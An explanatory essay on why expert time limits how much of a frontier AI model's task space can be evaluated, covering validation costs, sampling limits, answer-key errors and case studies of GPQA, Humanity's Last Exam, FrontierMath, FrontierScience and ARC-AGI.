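# Why frontier AI models can do more tasks than experts have time to check

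## How expert time limits the number of tasks that can be tested

A general-purpose AI model is a single system that people use for many kinds of work, such as translating a letter, repairing a computer program, summarising a contract or planning an experiment. The best-known examples are large language models, which take in and produce text. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. Companies, governments and researchers usually find out what these models can do by giving them tasks and judging the results. A task is a piece of work with an instruction, inputs and a standard for success. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models.

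For much professional work, such as a restructuring plan for a German factory, only a skilled person can tell a good result from a plausible bad one, and that person may need hours. Expert validation is the skilled human work of writing a task, confirming its answer, timing people on it or grading a model's output. The supply of this work limits coverage, which is the share of relevant tasks for which there is trustworthy evidence about a model.

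### From one task to a task space

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue only played chess, so its evaluators knew which activity to examine. Even a single activity can be awkward to evaluate. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) points out that it is unclear what to conclude about a machine that could beat the world champion and then lose to an amateur.

Users of a general model can combine tasks in arbitrary ways, such as solving an equation through Latin poetry, which is Burden's example. The task space is the set of all tasks that users could give a model, including these combinations. On Burden's account, generality expands it from almost a single point to a space with many dimensions. Evaluators who want to keep the same density of testing need exponentially more test cases as the number of dimensions grows, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Suppose that an office request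 varies in language, subject, type of document, length and intended reader, with ten options for each. That gives 100,000 combinations. If each takes an expert one hour to check, checking them all once would take one person about 50 working years. A sixth characteristic with ten options would raise that to about 500.

How much this matters depends on whether success on the parts predicts success on the combination. If it always did, evaluators could test equations and Latin verse separately and would not need to test them together. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of regularity. Experts graded six frontier models on 413 questions about European business decisions, and the models' relative standing was much the same in marketing, product and general business. In finance, however, GPT-5.5 did worse than its other results suggested. The exponential count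 therefore probably overstates the work needed for a rough picture of a model. But nobody could have identified the exception before the experts graded the finance answers, and Burden's point is that evaluators cannot know in advance which new combination will go wrong.

Burden proposes measuring underlying capabilities instead of adding up scores. An evaluator who knew how large a maze a system could reliably solve would not need to test it on every maze. This requires knowing what makes a task hard for a model, and people are not yet very good at that. NIST, the US standards agency, compared 22 models on a set of difficult science questions in its *New Report* of February 2026. It found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty labels and how difficult the questions were for the models.

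### Four uses of expert time

Writing the tasks takes expert time. For EuroExec, 47 professionals wrote questions based on cases they had worked on and gave each one a rubric, a list of separately graded requirements for an open-ended piece of work. They then had to revise each question or its requirements until an AI model met no more than 60% of the requirements on the first try, which took about 30 attempts on average.

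Other experts have to confirm that the task makes sense and that its answer or standard is right. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of professional work in which each of 1,320 tasks went through an average of five human reviews. Errors that reviewers miss have a lasting effect on scores. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older and very widely used multiple-choice test, contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% by answering correctly.

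A third use is the human baseline, which is the measured performance or completion time of people on the same task. Evaluators need it to judge whether a score of 60% is poor or remarkable. Baselines take more hours than the published ones suggest, because some attempts are unusable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) kept 286 successful baselines out of roughly 460 attempts by professionals. The rest included failures, attempts with problems such as forbidden AI help, and attempts at tasks outside the set.

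Experts then have to grade the model's output. In EuroExec, two experts independently graded every answer, and each spent around five hours on the six models' answers to one question. For 413 questions, that comes to about 4,130 hours, which is consistent with the total of more than 4,000 that Arnal and colleagues report.

A task only has to be written, confirmed and timed once, since the finished task and its baseline can be reused for the next model. Grading has to be repeated for every new model unless a computer can do the scoring. Arnal and colleagues warn that as they lose access to the experts who did the grading, it becomes infeasible to extend their results to newer models without redoing the whole study. Different graders would give different scores. When two of the study's experts graded the same answer, their scores correlated at only 0.52 on the rubric and 0.29 on a general five-point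 scale.

Experts also have to repeat the one-off work, though less often, because benchmarks saturate: leading models eventually score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them or shows their limits. On MMLU, the best score was 43.9% in 2020, but since 2024 frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and Lee notes that the differences between them could be noise. Evaluators then have to write a harder benchmark. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in mathematics, where tests went from school arithmetic to research-level questions in about five years. Each generation of tests took rarer expertise to write and more effort to verify, and it saturated faster than the one before.

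### What 10,000 expert hours buy

A budget of 10,000 expert hours is roughly five people working full time for a year. Lee reports that one evaluator pays programmers at least 50 dollars an hour, and at 50 dollars the budget comes to half a million dollars. If evaluators spend all of it on baselines and have two people complete each task, the number of tasks is 10,000 divided by twice the length of a task in hours.

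| Time a person needs for one task | Tasks covered, with two baselines each |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5,000 |
| 8 hours | 625 |
| 32 hours | 156 |
| 160 hours | 31 |

The money needed to time people on 5,000 one-hour tasks would cover only about 156 tasks that take 32 hours each. If one in three attempts yields nothing usable, that number falls to about 104. This budget leaves no money for writing the tasks, confirming them or grading any model.

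The lower rows of the table are the ones that increasingly matter. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time, and METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimated that it had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Open Philanthropy, in a call for proposals that ran until April 2025, offered to fund tests of dangerous capabilities and expected that good ones would take world-class experts days or more. Money alone may not supply the people. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has described trouble hiring enough researchers despite having raised funds, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

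Grading time also grows with the number of outputs per task. Evaluators usually want to compare several models. Each model has settings, such as how long it may reason before answering, and runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and memory and feeds results back to it. These choices affect the score. For example, a better prompt raised GPT-5's win rate on GDPval by 5 percentage points. A model can also succeed on one run and fail on the next, so evaluators repeat the runs. With 156 tasks, five models, two settings and three runs, experts have 4,680 outputs to grade. If two experts each spend an hour on every output, grading takes 9,360 hours, nearly the whole budget again, and each additional model adds 1,872 hours.

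On GDPval's public subset of 220 tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues took three outputs per task from each model and had three people grade each output against a professional's work. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which took over an hour each on average. Graders could rank several outputs together, so grading each model may have taken fewer hours than multiplying these figures would give.

Grading fewer repeat runs is a natural way to save expert time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates the uncertainty in a score into a part caused by the model's inconsistency and a part caused by the choice of questions. Repeating a question shrinks only the first part. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly, two runs per question cut the variance by a third compared with a single run, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than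 two thirds. Doubling the number of questions would also cut it by half. When experts grade by hand, they therefore learn more about the average score from an hour spent on a new task than from an hour spent on a repeat, provided that someone has already written the new task.

Researchers can save more expert time by choosing tasks that a computer can score. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, in which the computer compares the model's answer with a stored one, and only 13.0% used any human ratings. Practice may have changed since, but the published evidence from those years leaned heavily towards tasks with short, definite answers.

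Evaluators can also use a machine judge, an AI model that grades another model's output. OpenAI's experimental judge for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. In EuroExec, a machine judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did but exaggerated the gaps, giving the best model 4.54 out of 5 where the experts gave 4.14, and the worst 2.72 where they gave 3.04. Such grades are good enough to rank models but less useful for deciding whether a piece of work meets a professional standard. Results also vary with the judge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports that a frontier model without calibration to expert reasoning agreed far less with the experts' consensus, and that rewriting its prompt did not close the gap. Evaluators still need expert grades to check whether a machine judge is reliable.

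### Why not take a random sample?

A large task space is not necessarily a problem for AI evaluators, because they can estimate a model's success rate from a sample of tasks, much as pollsters estimate opinion without interviewing everyone in a country. Miller's framework treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen, possibly infinite population of questions. If a model succeeds on a proportion p of n independent questions, the standard error of that proportion is √(p(1−p)/n). With 100 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about 10 points either side. The formula does not include the size of the population, so 100 tasks give about as precise an estimate for a billion possible tasks as for ten thousand.

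This is a strong objection, and EuroExec supports it. Arnal and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples from their 413 questions to see how many they had needed. The typical sample of 100 questions separated every model from the next one in the ranking at the 1% significance level. They could have saved most of their 4,000 hours if they had only wanted the ranking.

The error bar formula assumes a random sample, which requires a sampling frame, a list of the tasks one wants to draw conclusions about. Pollsters can use an electoral register, but there is no agreed list of the things people might do with a general model, and most benchmark builders do not try to approximate one. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling, and 7.0% used nothing else. Another 12.3% consisted entirely of readily available data, and a further 27.0% did so in part. The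 formula still produces an error bar for such a collection, but for an undefined population of tasks.

Bean and colleagues give the example of exams that forbid calculators. These exams use numbers that are easy to handle, so a benchmark built from them barely tests arithmetic with large numbers, which language models struggle with. Adding more questions from the same exams would narrow the error bar but would not fix this. NIST separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and finds that two models can differ reliably on the first but not on the second. Even the wider population contains only questions like those already in the benchmark.

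Similar tasks also provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. Reading tests often include many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. When Miller accounted for this grouping on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the standard error was three times as large.

Burden expresses a model's overall performance as the average of its performance on each kind of task, weighted by how often that kind occurs, so the same model can have a different average in each workplace. If a model succeeds on 90% of routine letters and 40% of contract reviews, its success rate is 85% in an office where nine requests in ten are letters and the rest are contract reviews, and 45% in an office with the opposite mix. Frequency may not be the right weight either, since missing one clause in a contract can do more harm than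 writing a hundred clumsy letters.

Sampling helps least with rare failures. Suppose a model completes 300 independent trials without a serious error. A model with a true error rate of 1% would do this about one time in twenty, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. Evaluators can therefore rule out error rates above about 1% with the usual 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 serious errors in a million uses. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, evaluators would need about 30,000 trials without a serious error. If an expert needs an hour to check each trial, that would take three times the budget of 10,000 hours.

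Experts can estimate a model's average performance by checking a sample of tasks, provided they specify which tasks the average covers and how much weight each one gets. But sampling does not show which particular tasks the model will fail, and a hospital or bank often needs to know this when deciding where to use a model.

### HELM and the measurement of coverage

The best-known early attempt to measure test coverage is *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a Stanford University project by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022). They set out what one might want to test before choosing any datasets. They described each use of a model as a combination of task, subject area and language, and selected 16 combinations as "core scenarios", including question answering and summarisation. On average, earlier work had tested each of 30 prominent models on 17.9% of these scenarios, or about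 three of the 16. Some well-known models had no test in common, so they could not be compared directly.

Liang and colleagues ran the models themselves under the same conditions and raised average coverage to 96.0%. Technical problems with particular models caused the remaining gap. Standard conditions mattered because changing the wording of a prompt could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%. The resources they list went to computing, with $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time. Coverage could rise that fast because HELM drew heavily on datasets whose questions and answers people had already written, and a computer could calculate most of the scores.

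The 96.0% is a share of HELM's own 16 scenarios, not of everything that people do with language models. Liang and colleagues made "recognition of incompleteness" one of their principles and listed what was missing, beginning with every language except English. Burden, who considers HELM one of the better large benchmarks, shows how narrow its coverage of a scenario could be. The only test of sentiment analysis, which means telling whether a text is favourable or hostile, consisted of film reviews, and both summarisation datasets consisted of news articles. A model could score well on both tasks, and a user would still not know how well it handles customer complaints or academic papers.

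Models have since moved from answering short prompts to carrying out whole pieces of work, and the gaps in testing have changed too. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) examined 522 prominent benchmarks for the difficulties that come from working inside an organisation. In its example, a personnel officer has to settle employees' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the officer has to gather the facts from a handbook, a merger agreement and several people. Some of these sources conflict, and some are confidential. The paper counted six broad types of difficulty, including scattered information, divided authority and circumstances that change during the work. Only 118 of the benchmarks, or 23%, were presented as including any of them. Those that covered authority mostly did so through a written policy for the model to follow, and almost none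 involved work with colleagues.

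## Exam questions written and checked by experts: GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

A computer can mark questions that have one short correct answer, so experts do nearly all their work before any model takes the test. GPQA in the sciences, Humanity's Last Exam across academic subjects, and FrontierMath in mathematics all work this way. Experts spent their time differently on each benchmark, which helps explain how many wrong answers remained in the answer keys.

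### GPQA: two hours of work per question

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) appeared in November 2023. According to the leaderboard site Steel.dev, it has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Most evaluators use Diamond, a stricter subset of 198 questions.

David Rein, a co-author of GPQA, describes in a post on the NYU website how the questions were written and checked. An expert wrote a question in about 30 minutes. A second expert in the same field spent about 15 minutes trying to answer it, and the writer could then revise it once. A third expert tried the revised version. Three skilled people from other fields also spent about 20 minutes each on the question, with full access to the web. That adds up to two hours per question. At an average of almost $100 an hour, the project cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary. These figures are rounded,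 and the people from other fields actually spent more than 35 minutes per question, partly because they earned large bonuses for correct answers.

By this breakdown, half of the paid time went to people who could not confirm whether an answer was right. Their role was to show that clever people outside the field would fail even with a search engine. They mostly did fail, scoring 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

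The experts scored 65% on all the questions the writers submitted. Up to 35% of the questions could therefore have been faulty, although experts also make mistakes on good questions. Rein and his co-authors read the experts' comments and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to about 74% (65% plus a quarter of 35%).

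GPQA Diamond includes a question only if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. Some errors still get through, because two experts can reach the writer's answer for the wrong reasons. Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound, and guesses that the share is near the top of that range. Dividing the total budget by the number of questions gives about $270 for each of the 448 questions, or about $600 for each Diamond question.

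He also describes a question on quantum computing that shows how a single round of revision can miss an error. The writer had used a mathematical description of a process acting on a quantum state to describe the state itself. The first expert to check the question liked it and did not object. The second pointed out the error, but only after the question's one revision. The question also contained a wrong formula, though a physicist later told Rein that the intended option was still recognisable as the right one.

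Once experts have written and checked the answers, testing a new model takes almost no human time. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page gives December 2025 times for an automated version, which took about two minutes to run all 198 Diamond questions with GPT-5.1 and just under five with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes to complete 197 of them. For comparison, the experts in EuroExec spent more than 4,000 hours grading six models.

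GPQA stayed useful for about two years. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, against an expert baseline of 70%, and two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92% (Wang, Lin and colleagues, *FrontierScience*, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement listed scores for six recent models on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. All were between 92.6% and 96.0%. A score of 95% on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so most of the differences between these models could be noise. Models with similar GPQA scores can also differ widely on other tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3% on GPQA, within a point of GPT-6 Astra, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, it scored 19.1% and Astra scored 57.9%.

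### Humanity's Last Exam and the five-minute limit

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set out to cover many more subjects in *Humanity's Last Exam*. The organisers, the Center for AI Safety (a non-profit) and Scale AI (a company that supplies data for training and testing models), invited specialists to send in questions and offered a $500,000 prize pool. Every question had to have a definite answer that a computer could mark, which is why Scale AI describes the test as cheap to run.

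Each question submitted to Humanity's Last Exam was first tried on several frontier AI models, and it went forward only if they failed. About 70,000 attempts produced some 13,000 questions that passed this screening. Human reviewers then assessed these in two rounds, and 2,500 made it into the benchmark. The reviewers did not have to verify a contributor's full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

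The organisers' time limit is understandable. Having a second specialist spend an hour solving each of the 13,000 questions would have taken 13,000 hours, and for many topics few people could have done it. But reading someone else's solution for five minutes is a much weaker check than GPQA's, where two experts had to answer each question themselves.

The screening by models made the weak check more harmful, because a model can fail a question either because it is too hard or because the model answers correctly and the stored answer is wrong. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong stored answer, and that no model gave that answer. All 3,500 would have passed the screen and made up 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. A modest error rate among contributors can therefore become a high one among the questions that pass the screen. This effect grows as models get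 better at answering the sound questions.

### The audit of the chemistry and biology answers

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its researchers used one of their own agents, Crow, together with independent specialists. They found that peer-reviewed work directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% or so depended on interpretation (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a more exact figure for the contradicted answers, which comes to about 93 questions. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

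Some of these disputes are hard to settle even with the literature at hand. In the comments under a forum post, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, there is a claim that no snakefly has ever been found in New Zealand. One commenter counters that, according to the *Encyclopedia of Insects*, people introduced snakeflies there but the insects never established themselves. A published paper that contradicts an answer may itself be wrong, and FutureHouse also had an interest in showing that its agent could find errors.

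The organisers responded by running their own checks and revising their paper. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of questions overall, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. With a single reviewer, the rate was 25%. This suggests that part of FutureHouse's higher figure came from mistakes by the people or software doing the checking, but even by the organisers' own figure, experts disputed nearly one answer in six. The organisers also set up a bug bounty for reporting errors and started HLE-Rolling, a version they keep updating.

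A more thorough check followed in February 2026, when Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted only 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams of experts proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable, and the in-house experts chose or combined them, which gave another 1,143 usable questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

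Many of the 1,143 questions had a correct answer but a faulty written solution, which does not affect a model's score. The results allow a rough estimate of how many errors did affect scores. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose 38 points, from 14% to 52%, on questions where the experts changed the wording or the answer, and 10 points over the whole text-only set. If the changed questions account for all of the 10-point gain, they made up about a quarter of the set. Most of the other models' results imply a similar share.

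One of the corrections concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what fraction of the pieces the second model would accept if both were the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because hardware introduces small rounding differences. The corrected answer is exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer with experience running such systems might defend the original. Experts sometimes have to decide what a question was meant to test before they can say which answer is right.

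Alibaba develops the Qwen models, two of which were in the study, and using models' answers as evidence could bias the corrections towards answers that models tend to give. The published scores show no obvious sign that Qwen benefited. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points overall, while the other models in the same table gained between 7.8 and 11.5. All seven models also kept their order, apart from two that had been tied, so the errors mostly distorted the models' scores and had little effect on their ranking.

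Zhai and colleagues tried to repair questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle what is correct. They usually left doubtful questions in engineering and the humanities in the uncertain group, so the verified part of the exam covers a narrower range of subjects than the original.

### How wrong answers limit the highest meaningful score

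Suppose a share *e* of the stored answers is wrong, and a model never gives any of these wrong answers. If the model answers a share *a* of the remaining questions correctly, its score is *a* × (1 − *e*). The highest score a model could get by answering correctly is therefore 1 − *e*.

In OpenAI's September 2026 comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score on Humanity's Last Exam, 65.0% with tools. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%. The table shows what 65.0% would mean under three estimates of the error rate. The second and third estimates come from chemistry, biology and related subjects, so applying them to all 2,500 questions is only an illustration.

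| Share of wrong answers | Questions affected | Highest score from correct answers | Accuracy on sound questions if the score is 65.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.4% (organisers, all subjects) | 385 | 84.6% | 76.8% |
| 18% (organisers, biology, chemistry and health) | 450 | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| 29% (FutureHouse, chemistry and biology) | 725 | 71.0% | 91.5% |

The model still fails nearly one in four sound questions by the organisers' overall estimate, but only about one in twelve by FutureHouse's, which would leave it little room to improve on the exam. Nobody can tell from the score alone which estimate is closer to the truth. The uncertainty about the stored answers matters more than the sampling error, which is about one percentage point for 2,500 questions.

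In practice, a model can score slightly above this limit, because models sometimes give the wrong answer that is marked as correct. GPT-5.2 matched the original answer on 14% of the questions that Alibaba's experts later changed. If an otherwise perfect model did so at the same rate on the 385 questions in the first row, it would score about 86.8% instead of 84.6%.

Rein argues that a benchmark with many errors is still useful below its limit, where a higher score means more knowledge and better reasoning. Above the limit, he thinks further gains increasingly reflect skill at predicting question writers' mistakes. A model's training data might also have included the published answers. Scale AI keeps a private set of questions partly to detect this, since a model that scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones has probably been exposed to the public ones.

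Evaluators can also use high scores to limit how many of a benchmark's stored answers could be wrong. If GPT-6 Astra gets 96.0% on GPQA Diamond by answering correctly, at most about 4% of the stored answers are wrong, which fits Rein's guess that nearly all of them are correct. This limit doesn't hold if the model has learned to reproduce the errors.

### FrontierMath

Mathematics suits this kind of testing unusually well because a problem that takes days to solve can have a single number as its answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath by commissioning several hundred new problems from professional mathematicians. It kept most of them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training. A typical problem would take a specialist hours, and the hardest would take days. Each problem had to have an answer that a program could check and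 that a model would be unlikely to guess. Other mathematicians then reviewed the problems for correctness, clarity and difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 run from roughly undergraduate level to research level, and in 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a small set of harder problems.

When FrontierMath appeared in late 2024, the best models solved under 2% of its problems. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 35.4% of Tier 4. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of the second version of Tier 4, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0%. Changes to the problem set may explain some of the rise since April, but the rise is too large for them to explain much of it. Most of the September scores are consistent with a set of 41 problems, which would mean Astra missed one.

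A score that high is also good evidence that the mathematicians' answers were right, at least in the revised version. The mathematicians did the careful work that HLE's reviewers had no time to do, but the hardest tier still provided useful measurements for only a little over a year.

### Epoch AI's case that the recipe is used up

Four months before Astra's release, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declared this way of building tests obsolete. These tests use text-only tasks that a person could finish within several hours, that are easy to grade, and on which human experts do better than AI. Tests that combine all four properties now saturate. The article recommends dropping at least one of them, which takes more time and money, and how much more depends heavily on which one is dropped.

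Adding images is the easiest change to make. Epoch AI's staff bought a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled the parts and asked models which step of the manual each part first appears in. The best models scored around 40%, while people seemed to finish the task in well under half an hour. One person can still build a useful test like this in a week, and a computer can grade it. However, the gap between models and people may close quickly. The article lists ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles and games, as arguably part of this group, and by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on the latest version of ARC-AGI.

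Longer tasks can still be easy to grade. A model might play many card games in a row, to test whether it improves with practice as people do, or write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a machine can run. A computer can count the wins or test the compiler. The extra expense comes from measuring the human baseline, which can take days or weeks.

Testing models on work that is hard to grade takes up the expert time that short answers were meant to save. Epoch AI suggests submitting AI work to places where judges already evaluate people's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. Scientific conferences, law reviews and short-story competitions could do something similar. Evaluators would not have to invent a standard and train people to apply it, but the judges would still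 have to spend their limited time reading the entries.

The last option is to set tasks that no human expert can do. FrontierMath: Open Problems is Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program could check. Experts do not need to supply the answers, though finding suitable problems takes considerable skill. An overall percentage means less on such a test because nobody knows how many of the problems are solvable, and each success is more like a case study. Optimisation tasks, such as making a numerical program run as fast as possible, are easier to score. A model can beat the best human result on them and still have room to improve.

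### FrontierScience: from short answers to rubrics

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI built two sets of science questions, and comparing them shows what happens when evaluators give up easy grading. The Olympiad set has short answers, while the Research set has open-ended tasks that would each take a scientist at least three to five hours.

For the Olympiad set, 42 former medallists and national coaches wrote problems whose answer is a number, a formula or a short phrase. At least one other expert reviewed each problem, and a final review narrowed the set from more than 500 problems to the published 100. The set leans towards physics and chemistry because answers had to be checkable, and biology questions less often have a number or an expression as the answer.

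The Research set needed more checking for fewer tasks. Its 45 contributors were doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors. Each task had a ten-point rubric, and at least two other experts reviewed the task before the final review. The published set kept 60 of more than 200 tasks, 20 each in physics, chemistry and biology. Wang and colleagues added the extra review because they considered rubrics a newer and less precise way of grading.

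A chemistry rubric on phthalocyanines, a family of ring-shaped molecules, shows where the imprecision comes from. An answer earns a full point for correctly explaining why the traditional way of making them gives chemists little control over certain positions in the ring. It earns half a point for mentioning the method's limitations without that focus. The grader has to judge whether an explanation is good enough, which can't be done by comparing it with a stored answer. To avoid paying experts for this, OpenAI used GPT-5 as the judge. In its guidelines for the tasks, OpenAI reports that models' and people's judgments did not differ meaningfully when both used the rubric, but it gives no agreement rate.

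At launch in December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad set and 25% on the Research set. The Research score depends heavily on where experts set the pass mark, so the gap is not a good measure of how much harder research is than exams. A Research answer counts as a success only if it gets at least seven of the ten points. A model that got six points on every task would score 0%, and one that got seven would score 100%. Experts don't have to set a pass mark when answers are graded only on whether they match the correct one.

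The Research score is also less precise because it covers fewer tasks. With 60 tasks, a score of 25% has a standard error of nearly 6 points. GPT-5 tied with the newer GPT-5.2 at 25%, but the test could easily have missed a real difference of several points between them. OpenAI's models were also at a disadvantage because the writers had discarded or changed tasks that those models did well on. The same kind of screening let wrong answers into Humanity's Last Exam, although each Research task was included only after at least two specialists agreed that the task and its rubric were sound.

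## ARC-AGI and what a single benchmark leaves out

GPQA and FrontierMath needed specialists to write the questions and confirm the answers. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a test that avoids this, a set of visual puzzles that people can solve without training. It has grown into the ARC-AGI series, maintained by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of short computer games.

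### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet introduced the puzzles alongside a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which proposed measuring general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) builds on this idea by defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Success on one familiar task is weak evidence of that ability, because a system can also get a high score through memorisation or enormous amounts of practice. A program that plays Go better than any person may be useless at every other game. A test of learning therefore has to use tasks the system has not practised and measure how much experience it needs to learn them.

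Tasks of this kind also take very little expert time. The puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as simple geometry and the ideas that objects persist when they move and that some things pursue goals, so members of the public can set the human baseline. The designer of a puzzle knows its rule, and a program can check the result. On average, people take about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 and about five minutes for one from ARC-AGI-2. At five minutes each, 10,000 hours would allow 120,000 attempts.

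### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did poorly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to work through problems at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules. The best competition entry that year reached 24%, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner reached 91.25%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2, a commercial model, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

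These scores may partly reflect practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same format, check the solutions automatically and train a model on millions of these puzzles. The Foundation believes this happened, on purpose or by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or the colour each number represents, but the model used the correct colours in its reasoning.

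Specialised training can give even a much smaller model a high score on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that the company's researchers trained from scratch on ARC data. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one processor. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. The same ARC-AGI-1 score would suggest much broader ability in a model not prepared for the test.

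### How the Foundation built and tested ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, which the Foundation calls environments. Anyone can play 25 of them. The Foundation keeps 55 semi-private, for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private, for its competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing on the screen explains the rules or the goal. The prompt for AI models begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

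The Foundation set up a small game studio to produce the games. Its developers avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that new games differed from earlier ones by asking whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. Automated players pressed keys at random for up to a million steps to find levels that someone could win by luck.

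At a centre in San Francisco, 486 people tried 414 candidate games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, released with the data, puts the number of participants at 458. Participants attended 90-minute sessions and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game, once each, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

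The recorded attempts total 428 hours, or about three hours for each of the 135 games. That is more than GPQA's two hours per question, but none of it required a specialist. Designing the games did take skill, and the developers often found coming up with ideas harder than programming them.

The Foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person can finish them all. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, testers finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only two of 14 people finished the game bp35.

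### How the score is calculated

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the model took, the model's score for that level is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The cap stops a single lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The paper's printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum.) Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the model completed, and the total score is the average over all games.

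For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first of seven levels in the game ka59 in 37 actions and then got stuck. The first level counts for one twenty-eighth of the game's score, so it was worth at most about 3.6%. Opus scored 2.04%, which implies a human baseline of about 28 actions on that level.

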